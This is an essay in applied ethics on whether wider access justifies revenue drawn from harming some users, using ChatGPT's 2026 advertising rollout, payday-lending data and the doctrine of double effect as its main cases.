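# Can wider access justify a business model that profits from harming some of its users?

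## What is the argument from access?

Many services cost most of their users little or nothing because the firm makes money in another way. Broadcasters sell advertising, game companies sell extras inside free games, and banks charge fees to customers who overdraw their accounts. Part of that money can come from people whom the service harms, such as gamblers who cannot stop or players who spend more than they have. Defenders of these businesses often respond with the argument from access, the claim that a firm may justifiably earn money in a certain way because doing so lets other people use a service they could not otherwise afford. In early 2026, two AI companies argued publicly about this claim.

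### The quarrel over advertising in ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in the United States. Adults using the free tier or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, would see them. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads would let more people use the company's tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay", and promised that the ads would not influence the chatbot's answers. Five days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the same case at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

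Anthropic, a rival company whose chatbot is called Claude, responded with four commercials that mocked ads inside chatbot conversations and bought Super Bowl airtime for two of them, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In the tagline, Anthropic promised that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on the social network X on February 4. He called the commercials "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would never run ads of the kind they showed, and then changed the subject to who can pay. "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," he wrote, whereas OpenAI needed to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions" (Fortune, 2026). In the longer text in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, Altman argued that this matters because "access creates agency", and claimed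 that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the whole United States used Claude. He did not mention that Anthropic also offers a free tier, without ads.

Two years earlier, in 2024, Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said that he hated ads as "an aesthetic choice". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, sets these remarks beside the new policy. Altman also described ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI and argued that advertising puts a company's incentives at odds with those of its users.

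Money is the obvious explanation for the change. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cited internal documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the ads to a plan to diversify revenue before a possible public share offering. This doesn't refute the argument from access, because if ads do pay for poor people's use of ChatGPT, they do so whatever other motives the company's directors had. But if ads were a "last resort", OpenAI should be able to say what happened to the other options, and Simo's announcement described the subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong".

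The first ads appeared on February 9, the day after the Super Bowl. Over the following months, OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In May it opened a self-service system that let small businesses buy ads without going through a sales team. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83 countries, but its own figures of 63 in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

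Revenue grew even faster. OpenAI's run rate from ads, which is recent income scaled up to a full year, was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*, and $1 billion at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may well overstate annual revenue, since advertisers spend heavily around that day.

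OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Ads therefore brought in roughly 6% of its revenue at the holiday peak and 4% just before it. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 forecast looks out of reach, because even a run rate of $3 billion yields only $250 million a month. The 2030 forecast is twice the company's current annualized revenue.

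### The argument in five premises

The defence is older than chatbots. In 2018 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, criticized Facebook for making its money from advertising, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that a service meant for everyone, not only the rich, has to be affordable. Altman's complaint about products for rich people is almost identical.

Neither man laid the reasoning out in steps. Written in full, and in a form that could cover a casino or a lender as well as a chatbot, it goes like this:

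1. The service benefits the people who use it.
2. Many of those people cannot pay what it costs.
3. Revenue of the disputed kind pays for their use.
4. No better source of money would pay for it instead.
5. The benefit of their access is great enough to excuse the harm that comes with the revenue.

From these a defender concludes that the firm may go on earning money in this way.

The first three premises are factual claims, the fourth is mostly factual, and the fifth is moral. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and each has a weakness.

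The usual evidence for premise 1 is that people choose to use the product. More than a billion people probably wouldn't open ChatGPT every week if it did nothing for them. This is decent evidence for an encyclopedia or a chatbot, but much weaker for a slot machine, because someone with a gambling problem also keeps coming back.

In premise 2, "cannot pay" covers both people who lack the money and people who would rather not spend it. A poor household may be unable to afford eight dollars a month, while a salaried professional may simply prefer the free tier. The billions in Altman's reply include both groups, but a price would exclude only the first, since the second could choose to pay.

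Premise 3 is hard to check because a firm pools its ad revenue with its other income. OpenAI describes advertising as "one pillar" of its business beside subscriptions, services for companies and fees from software developers. Ads supply around a twentieth of revenue, so for now other customers and investors must be covering most of the cost of the free tier. According to OpenAI, people on the free tier can also refuse ads if they accept fewer free messages per day. For those people, at least, seeing ads increases how much they can use ChatGPT, but they could still use it without ads. The option might disappear if too many people took it, so it does not show that the free tier could survive without ads. It does show that access comes in degrees, and that a defender of the argument has to say how much access the disputed revenue provides.

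Premise 4 commits the defender to comparing ads with other sources of money. Ads could be better than shutting down the free tier and still be worse than public funding or higher prices for business customers. "Better" is also partly a moral judgment, since comparing sources of money partly means comparing the harms they do. When Altman called ads a "last resort", he was in effect stating this premise in advance.

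Premise 5 depends partly on how many people the business harms, how badly, and how much everyone else gains. But two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a modest benefit to a million users excuses ruining a hundred others, so no revenue figure can establish the premise.

OpenAI has not asserted premise 5, and it would be unfair to attribute it to the company. Simo, Friar and Altman spoke about benefit, need and funding, and did not concede that the ads harm anybody. Ads that harm nobody, such as furniture advertisements in a free newspaper, need no elaborate defence. The argument therefore needs premise 5 only once a critic has shown that the revenue comes with a harm, and the burden of showing this is on the critic.

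### Who pays for whom

Premise 3 relies on a cross-subsidy, in which money from one group of users pays for another group's use. Most cross-subsidies are uncontroversial, such as when a museum charges adults and lets schoolchildren in free.

Advertising works less directly. Advertisers pay the firm and recover the money from their customers, so people who buy something after seeing an ad end up paying for people who never do. In ChatGPT, ad revenue depends fairly closely on how users respond to ads. OpenAI reported in August that most campaigns there now use either cost-per-click bidding, in which the advertiser pays when a user clicks, or bidding that aims at a result such as a sale. A user who ignores every ad therefore brings in little money, and those who click cover the difference.

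The people who are harmed, the people who gain access, and the firm all have a stake in this business model. The firm profits from both groups of users and is usually the one making the argument from access, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them.

The people harmed and the people who gain access may be the same people. Someone might play a free game happily for a year and then, in a bad winter, spend the rent on it. Because the benefit and the harm fall on the same person, that player's own view of whether the free year was worth the bad winter ought to carry weight. It is different when the game ruins one player so that a stranger can play for free, because the stranger's enjoyment does not compensate the ruined player. A defender who adds up benefits and harms across all users treats these two cases alike, and much of the disagreement over premise 5 comes from people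 who think they are entirely different.

### Three ways revenue and harm can be related

Almost any large business harms some of its customers, so the fact that a firm does so proves little. The connection between that harm and the firm's profits is what matters.

Sometimes the harm is incidental. A public swimming pool charges for admission, and occasionally a swimmer slips on the tiles and breaks a wrist. The pool's owner would earn just as much if nobody slipped.

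In other businesses, harm accompanies high spending without causing it. A ski resort's keenest customers buy most of the lift passes and suffer most of the broken legs, so the resort earns a great deal from people who get hurt. But they are paying to ski, and a keen skier who never fell would buy as many passes, probably more.

Sometimes a business makes its money by harming its users. Suppose a lender breaks even on borrowers who repay on time and makes all its profit from late fees. Borrowers owe those fees because they have run out of money, and each fee leaves them with less. If everyone repaid on time, the borrowers would be better off and the lender would make no profit.

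Only the lender is a hard case. The pool's owner can lay rougher tiles and the resort can pad its pylons. These precautions cost money, but they do not cut off the income that pays for anyone's access. Premise 4 therefore fails for any harm they would prevent, because the same business run more carefully is a better source of money. The lender has no such option, because it loses revenue whenever it spares a borrower a late fee. If that revenue really does keep loans cheap for other people, then protecting some customers means charging others more, and preventing harm conflicts with widening access. The doctrine of double effect, which treats a harm that serves as a means more strictly than a foreseen side effect, is also most relevant to the lender.

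It is hard for outsiders to tell the lender from the ski resort. Either one could get half its revenue from a tenth of its customers, many of them in trouble. To distinguish them, an investigator needs to know what would happen to the income if the harm stopped but the enjoyable or useful part of the service continued. The relation between a firm's profit and the harm can also change without anyone deciding that it should. A company that tests thousands of small changes and keeps whichever earn the most may come to depend on its customers' worst habits for income.

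The growth of ChatGPT's ads does not by itself show whether they profit from harming users. In OpenAI's example, a person looking up recipes sees an ad for a meal kit, and it is hard to see how that harms anyone. Chatbot advertising would become a hard case if it made money because, for example, ads misled people or users could not stop using the chatbot. Altman's 2024 warning about a company's incentives is a reason to look for such harm, but it is not evidence that the harm has occurred.

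## What does double effect say about profit that comes from harm?

Defenders of the argument from access usually describe the harm as a regrettable by-product of serving people. The doctrine of double effect is a way to check that description. Under the doctrine, a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the idea for cases of killing, and later writers applied it to medicine and business.

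### The four conditions

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. Aquinas disagreed, arguing that one act can have two effects and the agent can intend only one of them. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to survive, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas added that it is wrong to use more violence than the defence requires.

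Later theologians turned this into a list. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The action itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
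4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The third condition is the means principle and the fourth is proportionality. Many writers pair proportionality with a duty to reduce the harm where possible. Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small. For a company, that would mean accepting lower profits.

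The standard illustration compares two pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The doctrine condemns the terror bomber and may permit the tactical one, even though both pilots are equally sure that civilians will die. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) uses the same pair of cases.

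Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm that nobody intended is still wrong if the good achieved doesn't justify it. The tactical bomber has to show that destroying the factory is worth the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but the act is still plainly wrong.

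### Selling drugs that sometimes kill

Business ethicists first argued about products that occasionally kill their buyers. Velasquez and Brady (1997), in *Natural Law and Business Ethics*, drew on the Catholic natural law tradition. According to Masek (2000), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics*, their reading of double effect lets a pharmaceutical company sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives. This view has some merit. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* takes a similar but less strict view, on which a few deaths from allergic reactions might be acceptable for a life-saving medicine but far less acceptable for an acne treatment.

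Masek objected that the strict rule would also forbid the sale of cars and alcohol. Masek held that a company may sell a potentially fatal product that saves nobody, as long as it warns consumers of the danger. Free markets, Masek argued, are often the best way to compare a product's good and bad effects, because buyers who know the risk can decide for themselves whether the benefit is worth it. Masek left out children and others who are not competent to make such a choice.

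The deaths in this dispute earn the company nothing. A patient who dies stops buying the drug, and the company would sell a harmless version at the same price. The company therefore satisfies the means principle, and the disagreement is only about proportionality. A warning helps with proportionality because it lets the people who bear the risk weigh it against the benefits themselves. It would not help a company that broke the means principle, because that company would still be planning to profit from its customers' misfortune.

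Masek's solution also has a drawback. If an informed purchase settles whether a risk is worth taking, then the buyer's consent provides most of the justification, and double effect adds little to it.

### The dependence test

Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, applied the doctrine to cases where the harm may be the source of profit. They reconstruct the agent's reasoning by repeatedly asking "Why are you doing this?", which leads toward the agent's ends, and "How will that work?", which leads toward the means. If any part of the plan would fail without the bad effect, that effect is a means, whatever the agent says about it. For a company, the dependence test is whether the business plan would still work if the harm did not occur.

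The two pilots show how it works. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the factory's machinery so that the enemy runs short of shells. Civilian deaths are neither the goal nor the means. If everyone in the neighbourhood had left the night before, the tactical bomber's raid would succeed just as well, whereas the terror bomber's would fail.

The test is to imagine the plan without the harm but with everything else left in place. Cancelling the raid would spare the civilians and also defeat the tactical bomber's plan, but that doesn't make their deaths a means. For a lender, the test is to imagine that people still borrow and repay, but without the damage that the critics complain of.

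The test is attractive for business partly because it relies less on guessing what anyone is thinking. A company's prices, forecasts and customer records show what its plan needs. The test alone does not settle the further dispute over whether the company could still claim to intend only the revenue.

### How a payday lender makes its money

Monge and Hsieh's main case is payday lending. A payday loan is a small loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. The borrower gives the lender a cheque, or permission to debit a bank account, for the loan plus a fee. Lenders ask for identification, proof of income and a bank account, but they generally don't check the borrower's other debts.

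The best-known figures come from *Payday Loans and Deposit Advance Products* (2013), for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, analysed about 15 million loans from storefront lenders in 33 states. The median loan was $350, the median fee was $15 per $100, and the median term was 14 days. On such a loan, the borrower owes $402.50 after two weeks, including a $52.50 fee, which is an annual percentage rate of 391%.

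The fee is small in dollars, but the loan is hard to repay because everything is due at once. The median borrower in the CFPB's data reported an income of $22,476 a year, or about $860 every two weeks, so repaying a typical loan would take nearly half a paycheck. Someone who was short of money two weeks ago now has to live on the rest. Many borrowers repay and immediately borrow again or, where state law allows, pay only the fee and roll the loan over to the next payday.

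The CFPB followed its borrowers for a year and counted each new loan or rollover as one transaction.

| Transactions in 12 months | Share of borrowers | Share of fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 2% |
| 3–6 | 20% | 9% |
| 7–10 | 19% | 15% |
| 11–19 | 34% | 43% |
| 20 or more | 14% | 32% |

Borrowers with eleven or more transactions made up 48% of the sample and paid 75% of the fees. The moral case relies on the 75% figure. The median borrower had ten transactions, paid $458 in fees and was in debt for 199 days of the year.

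These numbers probably overstate somewhat how heavily people borrow, because the CFPB tracked people who had a loan in the first month of the data, and frequent borrowers are more likely than occasional ones to have a loan in any given month. But the CFPB could not see loans the same person took from other lenders.

The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Annual Report of Payday Lending Activity* (2025) covers all customers of the state's licensed lenders. In 2024, 889,363 people took out 5.9 million payday loans, averaging $252 each, and paid about $246 million in fees. Customers with seven or more loans paid 75% of those fees and, based on the department's customer counts, made up 39% of all customers. Heavy borrowing is less common in California than in the CFPB's sample, where 67% of borrowers had seven or more transactions, but a smaller share of customers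 pays three-quarters of the fees. Because state law caps the fee on each loan, these customers pay more mainly because they take out more loans.

Storefront lending has shrunk, and California's lenders now make less than half as many loans as in 2015. But similar products have spread through phone apps. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *10 million Americans are using advance loan apps to get their paychecks* that more than 95% of payday loans made through these apps carried fees or "voluntary" tips.

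### Is the borrower's trouble a means?

Monge and Hsieh would ask why the lender makes loans and how those loans produce a profit. The lender makes each loan to earn a fee, and seeks a profit from many fees. A fee of about fifty dollars becomes profitable, after rent, staff and bad loans, through borrowers who pay it repeatedly. They do so mostly because repaying the last loan has left them short of money. The borrower's trouble is therefore part of how the lender makes its profit, which is why Monge and Hsieh hold that it is a means.

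A lender can reply that it only wants repeat customers, as every business does. A grocer also earns more from a customer who shops eleven times than from one who shops once, and is not usually accused of exploiting hunger.

The difference is why the customer comes back. The grocer's customer has eaten last week's food and wants more. A payday borrower who rolls over a $350 loan nine times has paid $525 in fees over 20 weeks to borrow $350, and still owes the $350. The CFPB found that borrowers with at least seven transactions a year took most of their loans soon after closing the previous one, most often within a day. Such a borrower is paying to postpone a debt, and each fee makes the debt harder to repay.

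Besides the share of fees, the California data contain another clue to whether the plan needs repeat borrowing or merely benefits from it. Some lenders buy customers from lead generators, firms that find would-be borrowers and sell their details. In 2024 the state's lenders paid $13 million for leads that produced 168,495 customers, or about $77 each. The average loan brought in about $42 in fees. A lender that pays the average price for a customer therefore loses money if that customer takes out only one average loan.

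That is evidence that the business depends on repeat borrowing, but repeat borrowing isn't necessarily harmful. Two or three loans in a year could each cover a separate emergency and do the borrower a lot of good. The 75% figure is therefore not the lender's harm share, the fraction of revenue that comes from use that harms the user. Loans taken right after the previous one are a better indicator, but estimates of how common they are differ widely. In California, about a third of all loans followed within a week of the last, by the department's percentages. In a 2014 follow-up covering more than 12 million loans, the CFPB found that borrowers had rolled over or renewed four out of five. Losing even a third of its loans would be serious for a business with high fixed costs.

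### Why painful treatment is different

Using harm as a means can't always be wrong, because that would rule out some medical treatments. Monge and Hsieh distinguish the payday lender from a doctor whose painful treatment saves the patient who suffers the pain.

Often the pain passes the dependence test anyway, since an injection would work just as well if it didn't hurt. But some procedures do depend on the harm. A dentist who probes a tooth and asks where it hurts is using the pain to find the problem, and a surgeon who amputates a leg to stop an infection needs the leg to come off. Some Catholic writers, including in the journal Health Care Ethics USA, argue that even then the surgeon intends only the health of the whole body, not the loss of the leg as such.

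A simpler explanation is that the harm benefits the person who bears it. Losing a leg saves the patient's life, and the patient can agree to the amputation beforehand. The heavy borrower's fees go to the lender and, if the argument from access is right, help keep loans available for other people. Amputating a patient's leg to fund a stranger's operation would need a very different defence.

The lender can still reply that heavy borrowers get loans too. If those loans leave them better off than they would otherwise be, payday lending is closer to the painful treatment than Monge and Hsieh allow. Whether they do is a factual question that economists have studied.

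### Do borrowers know what they are getting into?

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines two common explanations for heavy borrowing, that people might be too optimistic about how soon they will get out of debt or might give too much weight to the present. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, summarizes the experiment in *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. In early 2019, the researchers surveyed 1,205 customers of a large payday lender in Indiana right before or after they took out a loan. They asked how likely the customers were to borrow again within eight weeks, then checked the records.

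On average, borrowers in the comparison group put their chance of borrowing again at 70%, and 74% did. Allcott and colleagues had surveyed 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics, who had expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic. That was true only of the least experienced quarter of borrowers, who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months and underestimated their chance of borrowing again by about 20 percentage points.

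The evidence fit the other explanation better. The researchers offered borrowers a $100 bonus, payable in twelve weeks, if they took out no more loans for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Someone who sees a 50% chance of earning the bonus, and has no wish to borrow less, should accept something under $50. Borrowers valued the bonus about 30% more highly than such a person would. The researchers used a separate question about a coin flip to account for borrowers' attitudes to risk. Borrowers seemed to want the bonus partly because it would help them stop borrowing. When asked directly, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday loans.

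The $100 bonus had little effect. Borrowers expected it to cut their chance of borrowing again to 50%, but 70% of those offered it borrowed anyway, even though it was worth about two typical fees. Their self-control may have been weaker than they thought, or the rent may have been due and they had no other money. It isn't possible to tell which from the summary's figures alone.

The researchers used these answers to model the effect of regulation on borrowers' welfare. A ban on payday loans and a tighter cap on loan size each made borrowers worse off than Indiana's existing rules did. A 30-day break after three consecutive loans appeared to make them better off, because it pushed them to repay faster, as many said they wanted to.

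The study weakens one argument against payday lending, because critics can't claim that the typical borrower fails to foresee months of debt. Experienced borrowers foresee it quite accurately, and in that respect they resemble Masek's informed consumer. But new borrowers commonly fail to foresee it, and they seem to learn by repeatedly taking out expensive loans.

However, accurate prediction doesn't show that the debt is harmless. A smoker can correctly predict how much they will smoke next week and still wish to quit. When people will pay for help to avoid a product, their purchases are poor evidence that it benefits them. Masek's argument from the market is much weaker for these buyers than for a patient who reads the warning and decides that the drug is worth the risk.

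The result about bans matters most for double effect because, if it is right, borrowers as a group gain from having payday loans available, so the whole loan shouldn't be treated as the harm. But the same model points to a narrower harm, the extra rounds of borrowing that people would prevent if they could commit in advance to stopping. The dependence test should therefore be whether the lender could survive if borrowers stopped as early as they wanted to. The comparison with medicine suggests the same test, because a surgeon who knows two ways to save a patient should choose the less painful one.

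These findings warrant caution because the welfare results come from a model, not from observations after a ban, and the data come from one company in one state. The survey reached people who were taking out a loan, so it would have missed borrowers the lender had cut off after a default, who may have fared worst. An average can also be accurate even when many individuals are badly wrong in opposite directions.

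### Can access count in favour of an intended harm?

Suppose a lender fails the dependence test, and its profit relies on those unwanted rounds of debt. Whether wider access could still justify the business depends on how strictly one reads the means principle.

Traditional Catholic teaching forbids causing a grave harm of the relevant kind, such as the death of an innocent person, as a means to a good end, however much good it would do. On this reading, wider access cannot justify the harm. The number of people who obtain cheap loans is irrelevant, just as the number of lives the terror bomber saved by shortening the war would be.

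The absolute version may not cover debt, though. Its standard cases are killings, and even strict Catholic writers allow surgeons to amputate limbs. A few hundred dollars in fees is a lesser harm than death, and an eviction or a ruined marriage is somewhere in between. An absolutist who wants to condemn payday lending therefore has to argue that the harm is grave enough for the prohibition to apply.

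The weaker version, which many secular philosophers prefer, makes intended harm harder to justify without ruling it out. A reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means. Warren Quinn, who proposed an influential restatement of the doctrine, held that the more objectionable kind of harm needs more benefit to offset it. With invented numbers, one might require benefits to be twice as great as a side effect but ten times as great as an intended harm. An absolutist would accept no multiple for intended harm, however high.

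A defender of payday lending who accepts the doctrine of double effect needs the weaker version, because only that version lets access count in favour of an intended harm. Miller (2016) gives the industry's case for access in *Ending Payday Lending Would Harm Consumers*. Miller argues that without payday loans, borrowers would turn to something worse, such as illegal loan sharks, bank overdrafts or late charges on other credit, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on minorities and people with low incomes. Allcott and colleagues' result about bans gives this some support.

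In California, customers with six or fewer loans paid about $60 million of the $246 million in fees. If they had to replace all the revenue from customers with more loans, their fees would have to rise roughly fourfold, far above the legal cap. That is an upper limit, because a lender that makes fewer loans also has lower costs. Still, occasional borrowers seem to get a substantial subsidy from frequent borrowers, who make up almost four in ten customers. Weighing one group's gain against the other's loss is a question of proportionality, and theories of fairness disagree about it.

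Under either version, the lender would also have to reduce the harm where possible. A defence based on bans doesn't address this requirement, because showing that payday loans are better than no loans doesn't show that they are better than payday loans with a limit on repeat borrowing. Washington State limits each borrower to eight loans a year, and some lenders operate under that limit. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Spring 2026 Consumer Services Newsletter* (2026) lists 8 main payday offices and 22 branches. California, with about five times as many people, had 600 licensed locations in 2024. The two states differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the limit alone, but it is what one would expect if many lenders depended on borrowers who take out more than eight loans a year.

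## Can a firm say it intends the revenue and not the harm?

A casino owner whose profits come from people who cannot stop gambling has a good reply to the dependence test. The owner might say, "We want our customers' money, but their ruin is not part of our plan." Suppose a gambler loses the rent money and an aunt pays the landlord. The gambler isn't evicted, and the casino still keeps the money. The business plan works without the eviction, so the owner seems to intend only the revenue.

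A critic will answer that the harm is losing more than one can afford, and that the casino needs those losses. Both apply the test correctly but get different results because they describe the harm differently, and the test doesn't settle which description to use.

### The bomber who needs people only to seem dead

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In 1981 Jonathan Bennett argued that a terror bomber can frighten the enemy into surrender even if the civilians only seem dead until the war is over. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) gives a similar example, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters and their government believes they have died. On what McMahan calls the narrow conception of an intended means, people intend only what they believe is strictly necessary for their goal. Very few people who harm others for gain need the harm itself, so on this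 conception almost anyone could satisfy the means principle.

The obvious answer is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, and therefore intends to kill them. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives this answer but concedes that it doesn't work for more sophisticated cases. The casino is one of the harder cases, because the gambler's eviction comes after the casino has the money and doesn't help produce it, as the deaths help produce the appearance of death.

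*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) discusses a closer match, an example attributed to the philosopher David Lewis. Enemy leaders watching a city from far away see the explosion and are convinced that the city is gone, an instant before the blast kills anyone. The deaths come too late to be a means to anything, but the raid seems just as bad as ordinary terror bombing.

But some of the gambler's harm comes early enough to help produce the owner's revenue. Someone who has lost the rent by ten o'clock may bet heavily until two in the morning to win it back, much as one payday loan creates the need for the next. The owner's defence therefore covers only the harm that comes after the last bet, such as an eviction or a broken marriage.

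Philippa Foot tried to answer the problem with an example. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, floodwater is rising behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. On this view, anything very close to what people literally aim at counts as part of their aim. Fischer and colleagues begin their article with a Talmudic version of the same idea, that nobody can cut off a chicken's head and disclaim responsibility for its death.

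By this standard, an owner who means to take someone's last rent money also means to leave that person unable to pay the rent, because the two are nearly the same fact. A divorce six months later follows only through several further steps, and the owner could still call it a side effect. Foot admitted that the line between such cases is hard to draw.

McMahan adds that the appeal to closeness may rule out too much. A person's only defence against a murderous attacker might be a flamethrower. Followers of Aquinas hold that the defender can intend only to disable the attacker, although the flames will certainly kill him. But if killing people is so close to making them seem dead that the terror bomber must intend it, then killing the attacker is surely close enough to disabling him that the defender must intend it too. The doctrine would then forbid the self-defence that Aquinas wanted to permit.

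### Quinn's revision

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, stopped trying to specify how close a harm must be to what an agent intends to count as intended. On Quinn's version, a person exercises harmful direct agency when they deliberately involve someone in something in order to further a purpose through that involvement, and the person involved is harmed as a result. The harm doesn't have to be useful. Other ways of causing harm are indirect, including the tactical bomber's, since the raid on the factory makes no use of the civilians. Like the older doctrine, Quinn's version is meant to judge harms the agent foresees. Fischer and colleagues note that Quinn's definition doesn't require foresight, and that without this requirement a man who tricks an acquaintance into leaving the library could be a direct agent of the acquaintance's death in an unforeseen car crash.

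On this version, the casino owner's defence fails. The owner intends the gambler to keep betting because the betting pays the casino, and foresees that it will ruin the gambler. It makes no difference whether the casino could have done without the ruin, so the rich aunt is irrelevant. Quinn treats such harm more strictly because it involves an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". That fairly describes an owner who counts on a compulsive gambler for next month's income. The owner of a factory that poisons a river may be just as callous, but does not rely on the people downstream.

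Fischer and colleagues doubt that this difference matters as much as Quinn believed. In one of their examples, someone sends Mary, who knows nothing of the danger, to carry a bomb away from some valuable books, and it kills her. In another, someone moves the bomb from the books to the table where Mary is working. Quinn has to say that sending Mary is harder to justify, because she is useful only in that case. Fischer and colleagues think the two acts are equally hard to justify, and this seems right. Quinn's revision answers an owner who says that ruin is not part of the plan, but it gives no good reason to think that a polluter's conduct is easier to justify than a casino's.

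### Why a car maker is different

A car maker also needs buyers, means for them to drive its cars, and foresees that some will die doing so. Quinn's definition therefore seems to cover car makers as well as casinos. McMahan found the same problem in even more innocent cases. A court that summons a juror needs that person and restricts their liberty. Someone who asks a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm to close the car windows exposes him to a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning.

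Quinn tried to exclude such cases by applying the stricter standard only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention behind them. Selling a sound car with an honest description violates nobody's rights, so this restriction clears the car maker. But it may also clear the casino, because the owner can reply that no adult has a right to be refused a bet. McMahan objects that the restriction also excuses a nephew who asks his uncle to go out in a storm and close some windows, hoping that lightning will kill the uncle and the nephew will inherit. The request doesn't violate the uncle's rights, but the nephew's hope makes it much worse.

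It is more useful to ask whether the harm comes from the same source as the revenue. The car maker and the maker of a drug with fatal side effects earn their money from sales and gain nothing when a customer dies. The casino earns its money from the same losses that ruin the gambler.

Fischer and colleagues consider a similar condition, which requires that the harm come from precisely the aspect of events that serves the agent. They reject it because it would excuse the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead and could regard their actual deaths as incidental. That is a good reason not to use the condition as a complete account of wrongful means. But it still distinguishes the casino from the car maker, because only the casino meets this demanding condition.

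Every sale takes money from the buyer, but a car buyer gets a car in return, and most gamblers get an evening out for money they can spare. The condition therefore has to apply only to losses that harm the customer. It would also apply to a car dealer who lends to people who will obviously default and profits by repossessing their cars.

McMahan's own revision also takes the degree of risk into account, because it covers cases in which someone intends to affect a particular person in a way that they believe will cause significant harm or make it highly probable. A car buyer is unlikely to die in the car, and a stranger who walks into a casino is unlikely to be ruined there, even if the owner knows that ten of every thousand strangers will lose everything. But suppose the casino's records show that one customer has lost a month's wages every week since March, and a manager offers that customer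 a free room. The manager now knows that this particular customer is highly likely to be ruined. A casino that tracks its customers closely therefore finds it harder to use the car maker's defence.

McMahan also lists the victim's consent among the factors that cancel the objection to direct agency. Consent may explain why people can permissibly harm each other in games and markets, but it helps the casino only if someone who cannot stop gambling can really consent.

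### Acting because the harm will occur

Some businesses depend on harm that they don't encourage. A club might run a bar so that its members can meet, but cover the bar's costs only because three members drink far too much. Nobody on the club's committee encourages them, and nobody set out to attract heavy drinkers. But if the three gave up drinking, the committee would close the bar.

Frances Kamm would say that the committee doesn't necessarily intend the heavy drinking. She distinguishes between acting in order to produce an effect and acting because the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains the distinction with Kamm's example of a party. The host wants to have fun but would not give the party if it meant cleaning up alone. The host gives the party because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up, but not in order to make them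 feel indebted. Kamm calls her principle the Doctrine of Triple Effect because it adds this third relation to intending an effect and merely foreseeing it.

Kamm rejects a test closely related to the dependence test, under which people intend an effect if they would refuse to act without it. In her example, a host would cancel a party if the guests weren't going to feel indebted, but does not aim to make them uncomfortable. If Kamm is right, failing the dependence test does not prove that a firm intends the harm.

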